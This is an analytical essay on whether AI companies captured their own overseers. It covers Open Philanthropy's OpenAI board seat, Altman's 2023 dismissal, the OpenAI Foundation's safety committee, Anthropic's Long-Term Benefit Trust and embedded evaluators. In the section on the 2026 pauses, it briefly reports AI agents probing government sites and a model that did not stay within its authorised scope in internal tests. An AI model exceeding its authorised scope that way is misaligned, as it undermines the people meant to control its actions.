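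Forum users later argued about whether the grant had affected OpenAI's progress. One compared its research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a very impressive model. On those invented numbers, a lab with $100 million has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one success, and another $30 million raises this to 73 percent. A lab that can actually spend $1 billion is almost certain to succeed with or without the extra $30 million.

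A contributor who wrote of Open Philanthropy as "we" thought OpenAI was in the second position. Without the grant, he thought, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round sooner or received more from its other backers. He recalled Sam Altman's attitude as being that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join in, with no hard feelings if it declined. This is a participant's recollection, and he had a reason to think the grant harmless. But the original backers did have pledges outstanding, so the 23 percent probably overstates how much OpenAI depended on Open Philanthropy.

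The larger share also helps Ofer's argument in one respect, because if the money mattered, OpenAI had a reason to keep Karnofsky happy while the renewal was undecided. The vice-president posts of 2018 and 2019 both fell in that period.

### The allegation about the vice presidents

Ofer claimed that OpenAI "may have made these appointments while hoping to influence" Karnofsky as a director. Ofer supported this allegation about OpenAI's motives with the order of events and the general behaviour of companies, but had no document or witness from inside OpenAI.

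The best reply to the concern about capture is that OpenAI didn't create Karnofsky's tie to Dario Amodei, who was already working there, living with Karnofsky and advising Open Philanthropy before Karnofsky had a seat. By 2018 Amodei was a research director and one of OpenAI's best-paid employees. He also co-led the team that developed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and OpenAI could have promoted him on merit alone.

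Suppose he had a 60 percent chance of becoming a vice president on merit alone, and an 80 percent chance if OpenAI also wanted to please his brother-in-law. Learning that he got the job would then multiply the odds that OpenAI had the second motive by 80/60, or about 1.3. If we had thought the odds were 1 to 9, they would now be about 1 to 7. The percentages are guesses, but any realistic ones will give a small change, because he was likely to be promoted anyway.

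Daniela Amodei's appointment is harder to dismiss. She seems to have joined after the grant, directly as a vice president, when her husband was on the board. Few companies make a director's spouse a vice president, so the same calculation could produce a larger change. But she could have heard about a job there through her brother, who worked at OpenAI and had lived with her and Karnofsky. To judge her appointment, we would need to know who recruited her and who else OpenAI considered.

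A commenter who looked into the dates proposed instead that Karnofsky left the board because his wife was starting a rival company, and that OpenAI filled the vacancy with another person close to Open Philanthropy. That would have been an odd choice for a company trying to escape Open Philanthropy's oversight. Another commenter said this matched their own understanding.

This explains why the director left in 2021, but not why OpenAI hired Daniela Amodei in 2018. OpenAI could have hired her partly to please the director, even if the director later left over an unrelated conflict. Toner's appointment is slightly better evidence, since it suggests that OpenAI's board didn't object to oversight by people from Open Philanthropy. But she was appointed after both Amodeis had left, so the appointments no longer mattered.

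Karnofsky's later job doesn't support Ofer's argument either. He works on the Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic, where his wife is president. The policy sets the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. If the job were a reward for being a lenient director, we would expect it to have come from OpenAI. The hire does raise the question of whether family or merit got him the job. He had already written about voluntary commitments of this kind at the Carnegie Endowment, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

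### Was OpenAI buying an endorsement?

Hoffman made his argument about public backing in 2017, before OpenAI made either appointment. Some people had called the board seat cheap at 3 percent of OpenAI's eventual endowment. He thought the low price meant Open Philanthropy was giving up something more valuable than the money. If OpenAI wasn't getting a meaningful amount of money, it must have been getting something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public support for OpenAI as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which made the support very visible.

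Several commenters replied to his post. One, who disclosed that she was a friend of the person who most closely linked the two organisations, asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, since it had famous founders, full funding and all the talent it wanted. She suggested that OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a seat for free because it valued his advice, and charged for it only to make it easier to refuse others. Or Open Philanthropy might have had $30 million to spend on AI and found nobody else who could use it. She said she had made up these stories to show that innocent explanations also fitted the facts.

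Hoffman replied that he was considering only the reasons Open Philanthropy itself had given. If it had just wanted somewhere to put $30 million, its statement that the partnership was the main benefit would have been misleading. If OpenAI had only wanted Karnofsky's advice, it could have asked him to come and talk. He also worried less about people who already followed AI safety than about a donor who, a year later, would see OpenAI on Open Philanthropy's list of grants and take that as an endorsement.

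Another commenter disputed the 3 percent figure. She wrote that pledges don't necessarily turn into money, and that $30 million could be a much larger share of what OpenAI actually had. The tax returns have since shown that she was right. This weakens Hoffman's original argument, which assumed that the money was trivial. But he also argued that if the grant was large enough to matter, Open Philanthropy had helped to expand an organisation that he thought was increasing the risk from AI.

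I think Hoffman was right that the grant lent OpenAI some of Open Philanthropy's credibility, even though it also brought in real money. But a funder can endorse a company and still oversee it strictly. Open Philanthropy also proposed the arrangement itself, after OpenAI had asked for something narrower, which makes it less likely that OpenAI planned the deal to obtain an endorsement. To get from Hoffman's argument to capture, a critic would need to find a case where Open Philanthropy held back criticism to protect its own reputation.

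### Influence in both directions

In an earlier thread about the same appointments, a commenter found Ofer's kind of story believable and added that each organization may have been trying to capture the other. Open Philanthropy could have hoped to change OpenAI by giving it money in exchange for a board seat and the promotion of employees who cared about safety. The commenter thought this was a pretty good way to have an effect.

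Open Philanthropy announced that it wanted to play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety, but the idea that promotions were part of the plan is a guess. If the guess is right, OpenAI would have been giving its funder what the funder had asked for, and the promotions would count as a success for oversight.

The Amodeis' later conduct makes this version a little more plausible. Mathews and Goldman report that the Amodeis left OpenAI partly because they thought it was becoming too focused on commercial products and neglecting safety research. So OpenAI may have promoted people who cared about safety, whatever its reasons for promoting them.

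However, a funder that asks a company to promote safety-minded employees has to decide which employees qualify, and the commenter noted that this question remained open. If Open Philanthropy judged people partly by how well its staff knew them, Karnofsky's family and housemates had an advantage over equally careful researchers he had never met. He could have sincerely believed he was helping safety while also helping his wife's career. That would be a mishandled conflict of interest, and an accusation against him more than against OpenAI.

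Only a developer's attempt to influence the director who checks its safety work fits the definition of a captured overseer, because it undermines the check. A funder that tries to influence the developer's safety work is doing what it said it would do. Both could have happened together, but calling both sides captors confuses the two.

### What Karnofsky did with the seat

The public evidence is thin and comes mostly from people on Karnofsky's side. The forum contributor who wrote of Open Philanthropy as "we" reviewed messages from the time, talked to Karnofsky, and said that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. Another commenter recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to positive changes that she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement.

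OpenAI moved in some of the directions Karnofsky had planned to argue for. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* reproduces OpenAI's own account of 2018, when it published a charter of principles and its policy director testified before Congress about shared ethical norms. Policy analysis was one of Karnofsky's three aims. But OpenAI might have done all this without him, and nobody has shown which changes, if any, he caused.

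Karnofsky's most revealing decision as a director may have been whether to remove Altman. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a New York Times report that a senior scientist who left to form Anthropic had first gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. Three people familiar with the attempt said it failed. The Times dates the episode to 2021 and Mathews and Goldman date the departures to late 2020, but Karnofsky was a director at both times.

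If OpenAI's executives had won Karnofsky's loyalty with jobs for his family, we would expect him to have backed Altman against the researchers, even though they were about to start a company with his wife. We would expect him to have backed the researchers if his family mattered more to him. The appointments would have been a poor way for Altman to secure Karnofsky's vote in that dispute, because the relatives who had benefited were leaving for a rival. The proper course was probably for Karnofsky to disclose the conflict and stay out of the decision.

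### Applying the test

The first part of the adapted test is to state the benchmark. A critic has a good one in Karnofsky's task, which Open Philanthropy published in March 2017, before any of the disputed appointments. He was to help oversee safety and governance, and to argue for alignment research, policy analysis and basic research. But the task was so loose that a director could satisfy most of it by bringing up safety regularly, even if nobody listened.

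The claim fails on its second part, which requires repeated departures from the task in OpenAI's favour, because nobody has identified even one. While Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI created its capped-profit company and gave selected outside developers access to GPT-3. A critic could argue that a safety overseer should have resisted both, but we don't know whether he did. He may have supported the new company because he honestly believed that OpenAI couldn't fund leading research through donations alone, which the tax returns make plausible.

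The evidence on the third part, influence by the developer, is mixed. OpenAI apparently gave his wife and brother-in-law senior posts, which could have influenced him, but nobody has shown that OpenAI intended this. To show that the appointments changed his conduct, someone would need to know what he did before 2018 and afterwards.

If Karnofsky was a lenient director, other explanations would account for it at least as well as capture. Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI partly because it already agreed with OpenAI's leaders, so he may have had little to object to. He was also one of eight voting directors in both 2018 and 2020, so he could have lost every argument. The case for a conflict of interest is much stronger than the case for capture, because Open Philanthropy itself disclosed the first ties and the later ones were closer.

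Wei Dai alleged only an attempt, so a critic defending that claim would have to prove only that OpenAI made the appointments to influence Karnofsky, and could skip the second part of the test. On the present evidence, that motive is possible, but it is less likely than the ordinary explanation for Dario Amodei's appointment, and the question is unresolved for Daniela Amodei's.

### The records that would settle it

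In its 2018 return, OpenAI said that a committee of disinterested directors set the pay of its officers and key employees, and that its chief operating officer reminded directors of the conflict-of-interest policy every year. An annual reminder is a weak safeguard, and the committee may never have considered Daniela Amodei's pay, since she isn't among the employees named in the return.

In 2018 and 2020, OpenAI also answered "no" to the form's question about business dealings with directors' relatives. The question has thresholds and exceptions, and the nonprofit itself had only 11 employees in 2020, so a relative's job at the company it controlled may not have counted. OpenAI reported six independent directors out of eight in 2018 and four out of eight in 2020, but the form requires only a total, not names. OpenAI's notes on how it counted them would show whether it considered Karnofsky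 independent.

These private records would tell us more:

- **The grant agreement** would show how long Open Philanthropy's right to a seat lasted, whether it could stop later payments, and whether it had asked for anything about staff.
- **OpenAI's hiring and promotion files** would show who proposed each Amodei, which other candidates OpenAI considered and whether anyone mentioned Karnofsky.
- **Executives' emails from 2017 to 2019** are the likeliest place to find a motive, if there was one to find.
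- **Board minutes and votes** would show what Karnofsky asked for before and after the appointments, and when he stepped aside.
- **Open Philanthropy's reviews of the grant** would show how it answered its own questions about whether OpenAI had changed.

An email suggesting that OpenAI hire Daniela Amodei to keep her husband, Karnofsky, friendly would prove an attempt to influence him, but he might have gone on opposing the executives anyway. A hiring file showing that several interviewers ranked her above outside candidates would remove most of the reason for suspicion. If the board minutes showed that he pressed for safety work as hard in 2019 as in 2017, the claim that OpenAI captured him would be wrong even if the email existed.

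OpenAI controls most of these records, but Open Philanthropy could at least publish what it concluded when the three years ended, leaving out OpenAI's secrets.

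## Worked case: the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023

Helen Toner, who apparently took over Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, was one of the four directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Outsiders don't know how Karnofsky voted, but they know about this decision and what happened to the directors who made it.

### The directors who removed Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members at the time, including Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman. The other four, Toner, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Altman. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, recounts that employees then threatened to quit en masse and join Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Microsoft assured all of them of jobs. Altman returned within days, and D'Angelo was the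 only one of the four who kept his seat.

Firing a chief executive is not lenient treatment, so Altman's dismissal counts against capture. His reinstatement is harder to classify. The board was supposed to serve the nonprofit's mission, and one of the former directors later said they had removed Altman to make OpenAI better able to achieve it. By that standard, taking him back looks like a departure from the board's task. Carpenter and Moss also count threats of retaliation as a method of capture, and the employees' threat was very effective.

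Even so, the claim fails the adapted test, which requires repeated departures from the mission. The directors gave way once, and it is unclear whether even that was a departure. If they had refused, the nonprofit might have been left controlling a nearly empty company while the same researchers did the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them.

OpenAI's board is better described as defeated than captured. The directors used their strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, but the employees who could quit and the supplier that could cut off the company's computing had more power. Stricter or more independent directors would have faced the same threat, so to make a future dismissal last, OpenAI would have had to depend less on those employees and that supplier.

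### Why the board lost

The Harvard chapter explains the board's defeat by adapting *amoral drift*, a theory the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales proposed for why public companies tend to abandon their social commitments. In their example, a bidder offers a good price to a company's thousands of shareholders and plans to raise profits by polluting more. Each shareholder dislikes the pollution, but feels responsible for it only to the extent that her own decision could cause it.

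Suppose one shareholder would gain $100 from the bid, but would pay $5,000 to prevent the pollution if the choice were hers alone. If her shares have one chance in 10,000 of deciding the outcome, the pollution counts for only 50 cents in her decision, so she sells. The others reason the same way, and the bidder wins even if almost everyone would have preferred a clean company. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and adopt the more profitable, dirtier strategy themselves.

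The usual defence is to take power away from shareholders, for example by giving some shares extra votes or putting a charitable foundation's board in charge. OpenAI had taken this as far as possible, since its nonprofit board had no shareholders. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic had protected themselves against the wrong people. They had given large stakes in their future profits to employees and technology suppliers, whom the chapter calls *superstakeholders*. An unhappy ordinary shareholder can sell, but these groups can stop the company from working.

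Owning shares also changes what employees want. A salaried employee gains little if a risky strategy succeeds and may lose her job if it fails, so she has reason to prefer caution, but an employee with shares can become rich if the risk pays off. While Altman was out, outside investors were pulling out of employee share sales and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. In February 2024, after his return, OpenAI closed a sale in which employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so a $1 million holding had grown to about $2.8 million.

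Microsoft had a different kind of leverage. Altman had once told an interviewer that Microsoft would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work if it cut off access to its servers.

The chapter describes its account of those days as speculative. Employees had money at stake, but they may also have liked Altman, or distrusted a board that accused him of not being "consistently candid" without explaining what he had done. To separate these motives, one could check whether employees with few or no shares were less willing to threaten to leave.

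Even if money was the main motive, amoral drift is a broader idea than capture, because a company can drift when its staff and suppliers want growth, without anybody trying to influence its overseers. In 2023, employees and an investor did deliberately pressure OpenAI's board, but a critic would have to show how far OpenAI's executives organised this before blaming the company.

One idea in the chapter is to pay employees in shares, giving them more after, say, three years if the company has met its safety goals and fewer if it has caused accidents. But whoever measures safety would control a large part of everyone's pay, and some dangers may not appear until decades after the shares are handed out. Another idea is for the company to issue bonds that it doesn't have to repay if it achieves its social goals. It could then pay people in cash instead of shares, but it would need investors willing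 to lose money for the sake of safety, and according to the chapter, there are probably too few of them.

### Did Altman gain a friendlier board?

The old directors' defeat doesn't show whether their replacements were independent. The co-option measure, the share of directors appointed after the chief executive took office, gives a rough indication. Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, so the measure counts directors appointed since then.

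| Date | Directors | Appointed after Altman became chief executive | Co-option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissal | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner | Toner | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |
| Late November 2023 | D'Angelo, Larry Summers, Bret Taylor | Summers, Taylor | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| March 2024 | Altman, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo, Summers, Taylor | All except Altman and D'Angelo | 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71 |

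OpenAI's co-option score rose from well below to well above 0.47, the average Coles and colleagues found at listed American companies. This fits their finding that less co-opted boards are quicker to dismiss a chief executive who performs badly. But one company can't confirm that finding, and OpenAI's directors weren't reacting to a falling share price.

The result depends on how we count founders. Brockman and Sutskever founded OpenAI with Altman, but they were already directors when he became chief executive, so neither counts as co-opted. A board can therefore score low even when its directors are close to the chief executive, and Brockman did side with Altman. Altman counts towards the size of the board but not as a co-opted director, because the measure is meant to identify people who may owe him their seats, and he can't oversee himself. Counting his return to the board in March 2024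 as a new appointment would raise the score to 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86.

The score also depends on when Altman's tenure began. If we count it from his return in November 2023 and treat Summers and Taylor as having arrived with him, only three of the seven directors in March 2024 joined after him. The score is then 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43, which is slightly below average.

These numbers don't show who picked the new directors. Summers and Taylor joined as part of the agreement that brought Altman back, so the directors who had fired him had some say in choosing them. According to the Harvard chapter, directors focused on AI safety were replaced mostly by people from senior positions in government and the technology industry. Such people may have cared less about safety from the start, or may simply have known more about running a large company. A critic alleging co-option would need to know which candidates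 Altman proposed and which he refused. Evidence that OpenAI had captured the new directors would have to include decisions in which they neglected the mission after they joined.

### A foundation that oversees its own directors

Before OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit controlled a set of subsidiaries that capped investors' profits at up to 100 times what they put in. Afterwards, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26 percent of a public benefit corporation that ran the business. The other shareholders could outvote the Foundation if each share carried an equal vote in board elections, but the Foundation has a special right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

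The Harvard chapter, written before the restructuring, warned that becoming a public benefit corporation would give OpenAI wide latitude in balancing its mission against profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that narrow this latitude. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. A safety and security committee of the Foundation's board can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

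When OpenAI's restructuring took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The main exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the safety committee. The attorneys general wanted the committee's chair to stay off the company's board, but he can attend its meetings as an observer.

Critics argue that this overlap defeats the purpose of having a foundation. If the company's directors approve a reckless release, mostly the same people would have to decide that they had failed and dismiss themselves. Two boards with the same members also can't do much of the mutual monitoring that Abbott and colleagues recommend as a safeguard against capture.

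The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the company. A 10 percent fall in a $130 billion stake would cost it $13 billion, more than 300 times its recent $40.5 million round of grants. A director could sincerely believe that delaying a model would harm charities the Foundation might otherwise support. That belief could make her less strict about safety even if nobody at the company tried to influence her.

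There is a reasonable case for the overlap, because a director who attends the company's meetings doesn't have to rely on a summary that executives prepare for a separate board. The Harvard chapter suggests that the old nonprofit board was so far removed from the company's daily life that it misjudged how employees and Microsoft would react to Altman's dismissal.

Research on foundation-owned companies supports both sides. According to the chapter, some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers seems to help keep the profit motive from taking over. But these companies also do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as virtual owners of the business, which is easier for people who know it well.

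The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments, so they do not have to rely only on the directors' goodwill. This makes OpenAI's arrangement less purely private than an ordinary board. But they must first learn about a violation, and they depend on OpenAI for much of their information.

The overlap would be less worrying if the safety committee could act independently. Its chair's separation from the company helps, but if the other members are company directors, they can outvote him. A committee with a majority from outside the company's board would be a stronger check, although its members would have to work harder to find out what was happening.

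#### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has recently made the kind of decisions the committee can impose. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its latest models, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

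It isn't publicly clear whether the committee ordered these steps, approved them or heard about them afterwards. If it ordered them over the executives' objections, that would be strong evidence of independence. If the executives decided on their own, perhaps because they feared lawsuits or new legislation, the pauses would show that OpenAI sometimes accepts delays but would be little evidence of how strong the committee is.

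Under the adapted test, OpenAI's critics have a better benchmark than they had in Karnofsky's case, because the committee accepted a specific task and had the power to carry it out. But the critics haven't shown that the committee repeatedly failed at this task, or that OpenAI influenced it to fail. The overlap creates a serious conflict of interest and a weak structure for oversight. To show capture, critics would need something like a series of test results that should have led the committee to stop a release, and evidence of why it didn't.

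OpenAI could publish the committee's votes after each major release or pause, with the technical details removed. Outsiders could then see whether the committee ever disagreed with the executives.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has none of the company's directors on it, holds a special class of stock, Class T, that elects directors but earns no money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), published three weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, describes how the trust would gradually gain the right to elect more of the board.

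According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The company's seven co-founders hold another special share, Class F, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust could elect four of the seven directors when trading began on November 19.

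#### Choosing and paying the trustees

Anthropic's board appointed the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though Anthropic says they do so in consultation with the company. Consultation might mean that Anthropic suggests a few candidates, or that the trustees never choose anyone it dislikes. The names of rejected candidates would help show which is the case.

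Four trustees were in office in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is an astrophysicist. All four are distinguished and have little obvious reason to fear Anthropic, but none built a career in AI safety research, so they may need independent experts to check Anthropic's technical claims.

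Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so unlike the OpenAI Foundation, they don't lose money when a delay lowers the share price. Their fees could still affect their independence, so anyone judging it should also ask how much they earn, who sets the amount and whether it depends on reappointment.

Trustees can also hope for jobs at Anthropic. The fifth seat became vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. As a former justice of California's Supreme Court, he was an obvious candidate for the job, and nothing public suggests he earned it by being lenient. But a visible move from overseer to executive can influence the remaining trustees, as De Chiara and Schwarz's model of job rewards predicts. A simple safeguard would be to bar trustees from working for Anthropic for several years after they leave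 the trust.

#### A majority of four, or of three

The trust can lose its majority on the seven-member board if one of its four seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board shortly before the share sale. The common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, and investors holding preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

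With one seat empty, the board was evenly divided between the trust's three directors and three others. Under the company's certificate of incorporation at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break a tie. So if the board had split along these lines over a dangerous release, he would have had the deciding vote, even though the trust was entitled to a majority.

The trustees could have ended this by appointing a fourth director, and loops urged them to do so. Their failure to act for several months is the closest thing to leniency in the public record. The delay may be innocent, since good directors for such a company are hard to find and Anthropic was about to change its structure anyway. To treat the delay as part of a pattern, a critic would need to know when the trustees began looking and whether Anthropic discouraged any candidates.

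The new structure seems to complicate the trust's control of one board seat. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a machine-made summary of a CTV News story, reports that the trust directly elects three directors and nominates a seventh, but that appointing or removing the seventh requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. The summary isn't an ideal source for such an important detail, but thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others.

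If the summary is right, the trust is guaranteed to choose only three of seven directors, one short of a majority. It can block a candidate for the seventh seat by refusing to nominate her, but the committee can also block the trust's choice. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. An executive would then help choose the director who could decide whether the board opposes the executives, which creates a clear opportunity for board co-option, even if nobody has misused it.

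The co-option measure would not capture this. Of the six directors listed, four joined after Dario Amodei became chief executive, if we count his sister, a co-founder, as a director from the start. The score is therefore 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, the same as OpenAI's just after Altman's return. But the trust chose three of Anthropic's four newcomers, so the score greatly overstates how many owed their seats to the chief executive.

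The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). It would have to elect directors willing to do it, and they would then face the problem that OpenAI's board failed to overcome.

#### Who can overrule the trust?

The original trust terms allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change them without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard forum post. Before the share sale, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation contained no similar power, and converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. From this, loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

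The founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to thezvi's reading of the 2026 filing. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on limited matters, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Needing the employees' support makes an override harder, but it also gives employees, whom the Harvard chapter describes as one of the main threats to a company's mission, a formal role in removing the trust's check on the company.

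Some override makes sense because trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or use their power for an unrelated cause, and humanity can't vote them out. But the trustees know they could lose their power if they are too strict. A critic who thinks this makes them lenient would need to show that they softened a decision because of the override. If the founders and employees openly removed the trust's powers, that would again be defeat rather than capture.

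Lawsuits may also push trustees toward leniency. The Harvard chapter reports that the company and groups of long-term stockholders can sue trustees who break the terms of the trust. Stockholders might sue trustees who hurt the company, but they are unlikely to sue over something unsafe and profitable. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the reward for reporting bad news could be negative, because trustees risk a penalty only for being strict. Giving a state attorney general or an independent charity the right to sue would make the risks of strictness and leniency more even.

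#### Pressure after the share sale

Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust, so the hostile bid in Hart and Zingales' theory is unlikely to succeed. But Anthropic still has superstakeholders. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and that Nvidia, Microsoft and other suppliers had joined a $26 billion private placement. Many of the strategic partners hold Class N shares, which have no ordinary vote, but a supplier of computing power can still put pressure on Anthropic by changing its supply terms.

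Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A long pause would make those commitments harder to pay for. The board has more freedom in the short term, since $69.8 billion was due within 12 months and the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic could afford a delay of some months, though its staff and suppliers might not like it.

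In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its public benefit. thezvi thinks the filing still plays down both the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and the danger itself. A prospectus is written to sell shares, so its tone is weak evidence of what trustees or directors would do in a crisis. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell quoted in the Head Topics summary, says the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly.

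Kreps also worries that people immersed in Silicon Valley may not ask the right questions about public benefit, which is close to Kwak's idea of cultural capture. The trustees' varied careers should help, because most of their colleagues and friends are probably outside the industry. Regular contact with Anthropic's leaders could gradually reduce this advantage.

Anthropic calls the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI. Critics can judge the trust by that standard, but it is vague, because a trustee could meet it by asking polite questions or by replacing half the board. Nobody has identified repeated departures from it in the company's favour, though jobs, consultation and the override could still have an influence. On this evidence, Anthropic hasn't captured its trust. Weakness is the more pressing concern, since the trust may not have a guaranteed majority and its members may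 lack the expertise to know when to use one.

### Evaluators inside the company

Boards and trusts depend on people who can tell them whether a model is safe. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will embed evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

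Embedded evaluators could learn far more than a testing firm that receives a finished model for a week. They could see early results, talk to researchers and notice when executives dropped an inconvenient test. But working alongside the people they evaluate could also make them less independent. Bank examiners who work inside banks face the same problem. Rotating them between companies is one way to limit it, though they would lose some of what they have learned.

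Whoever appoints and pays the evaluators will have a lot of influence over them. Suppose an evaluation group earns $10 million a year, $8 million of it from one developer. If the developer ended the contract because of a report, the group would lose most of its staff. If a foundation paid the $8 million instead, the developer could still punish the group by withdrawing its access. The agreement should therefore guarantee access for a fixed period and let the evaluators publish their main findings without the developer's permission.

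The White House accord of September 29 raises the same issue. In it, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies agreed to internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

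A board committee's independence depends on the independence of the people who appoint it. When Anthropic filed for its share sale, its board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust, according to loops. That is a better start than having two directors chosen by the founders. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee could oversee safety, but the Foundation's and the company's boards would still overlap.

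The external auditor could be the more useful of the two if the companies don't choose it. An auditor whom the developer selects, pays and can dismiss would be in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat before Duflo and colleagues changed the rules. The six companies could copy the new rules by paying into a common fund that assigns the auditors and rechecks their work. Few groups can evaluate the most advanced models, though, so an auditor might still hope for work from the same developer later.

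It is too early to apply the whole test to these evaluators and auditors, because finding a pattern requires a record of their decisions. The companies can make later judgments much easier by publishing each contract now, including what the evaluator must check, who can end the arrangement and what happens if the evaluator finds a serious problem.
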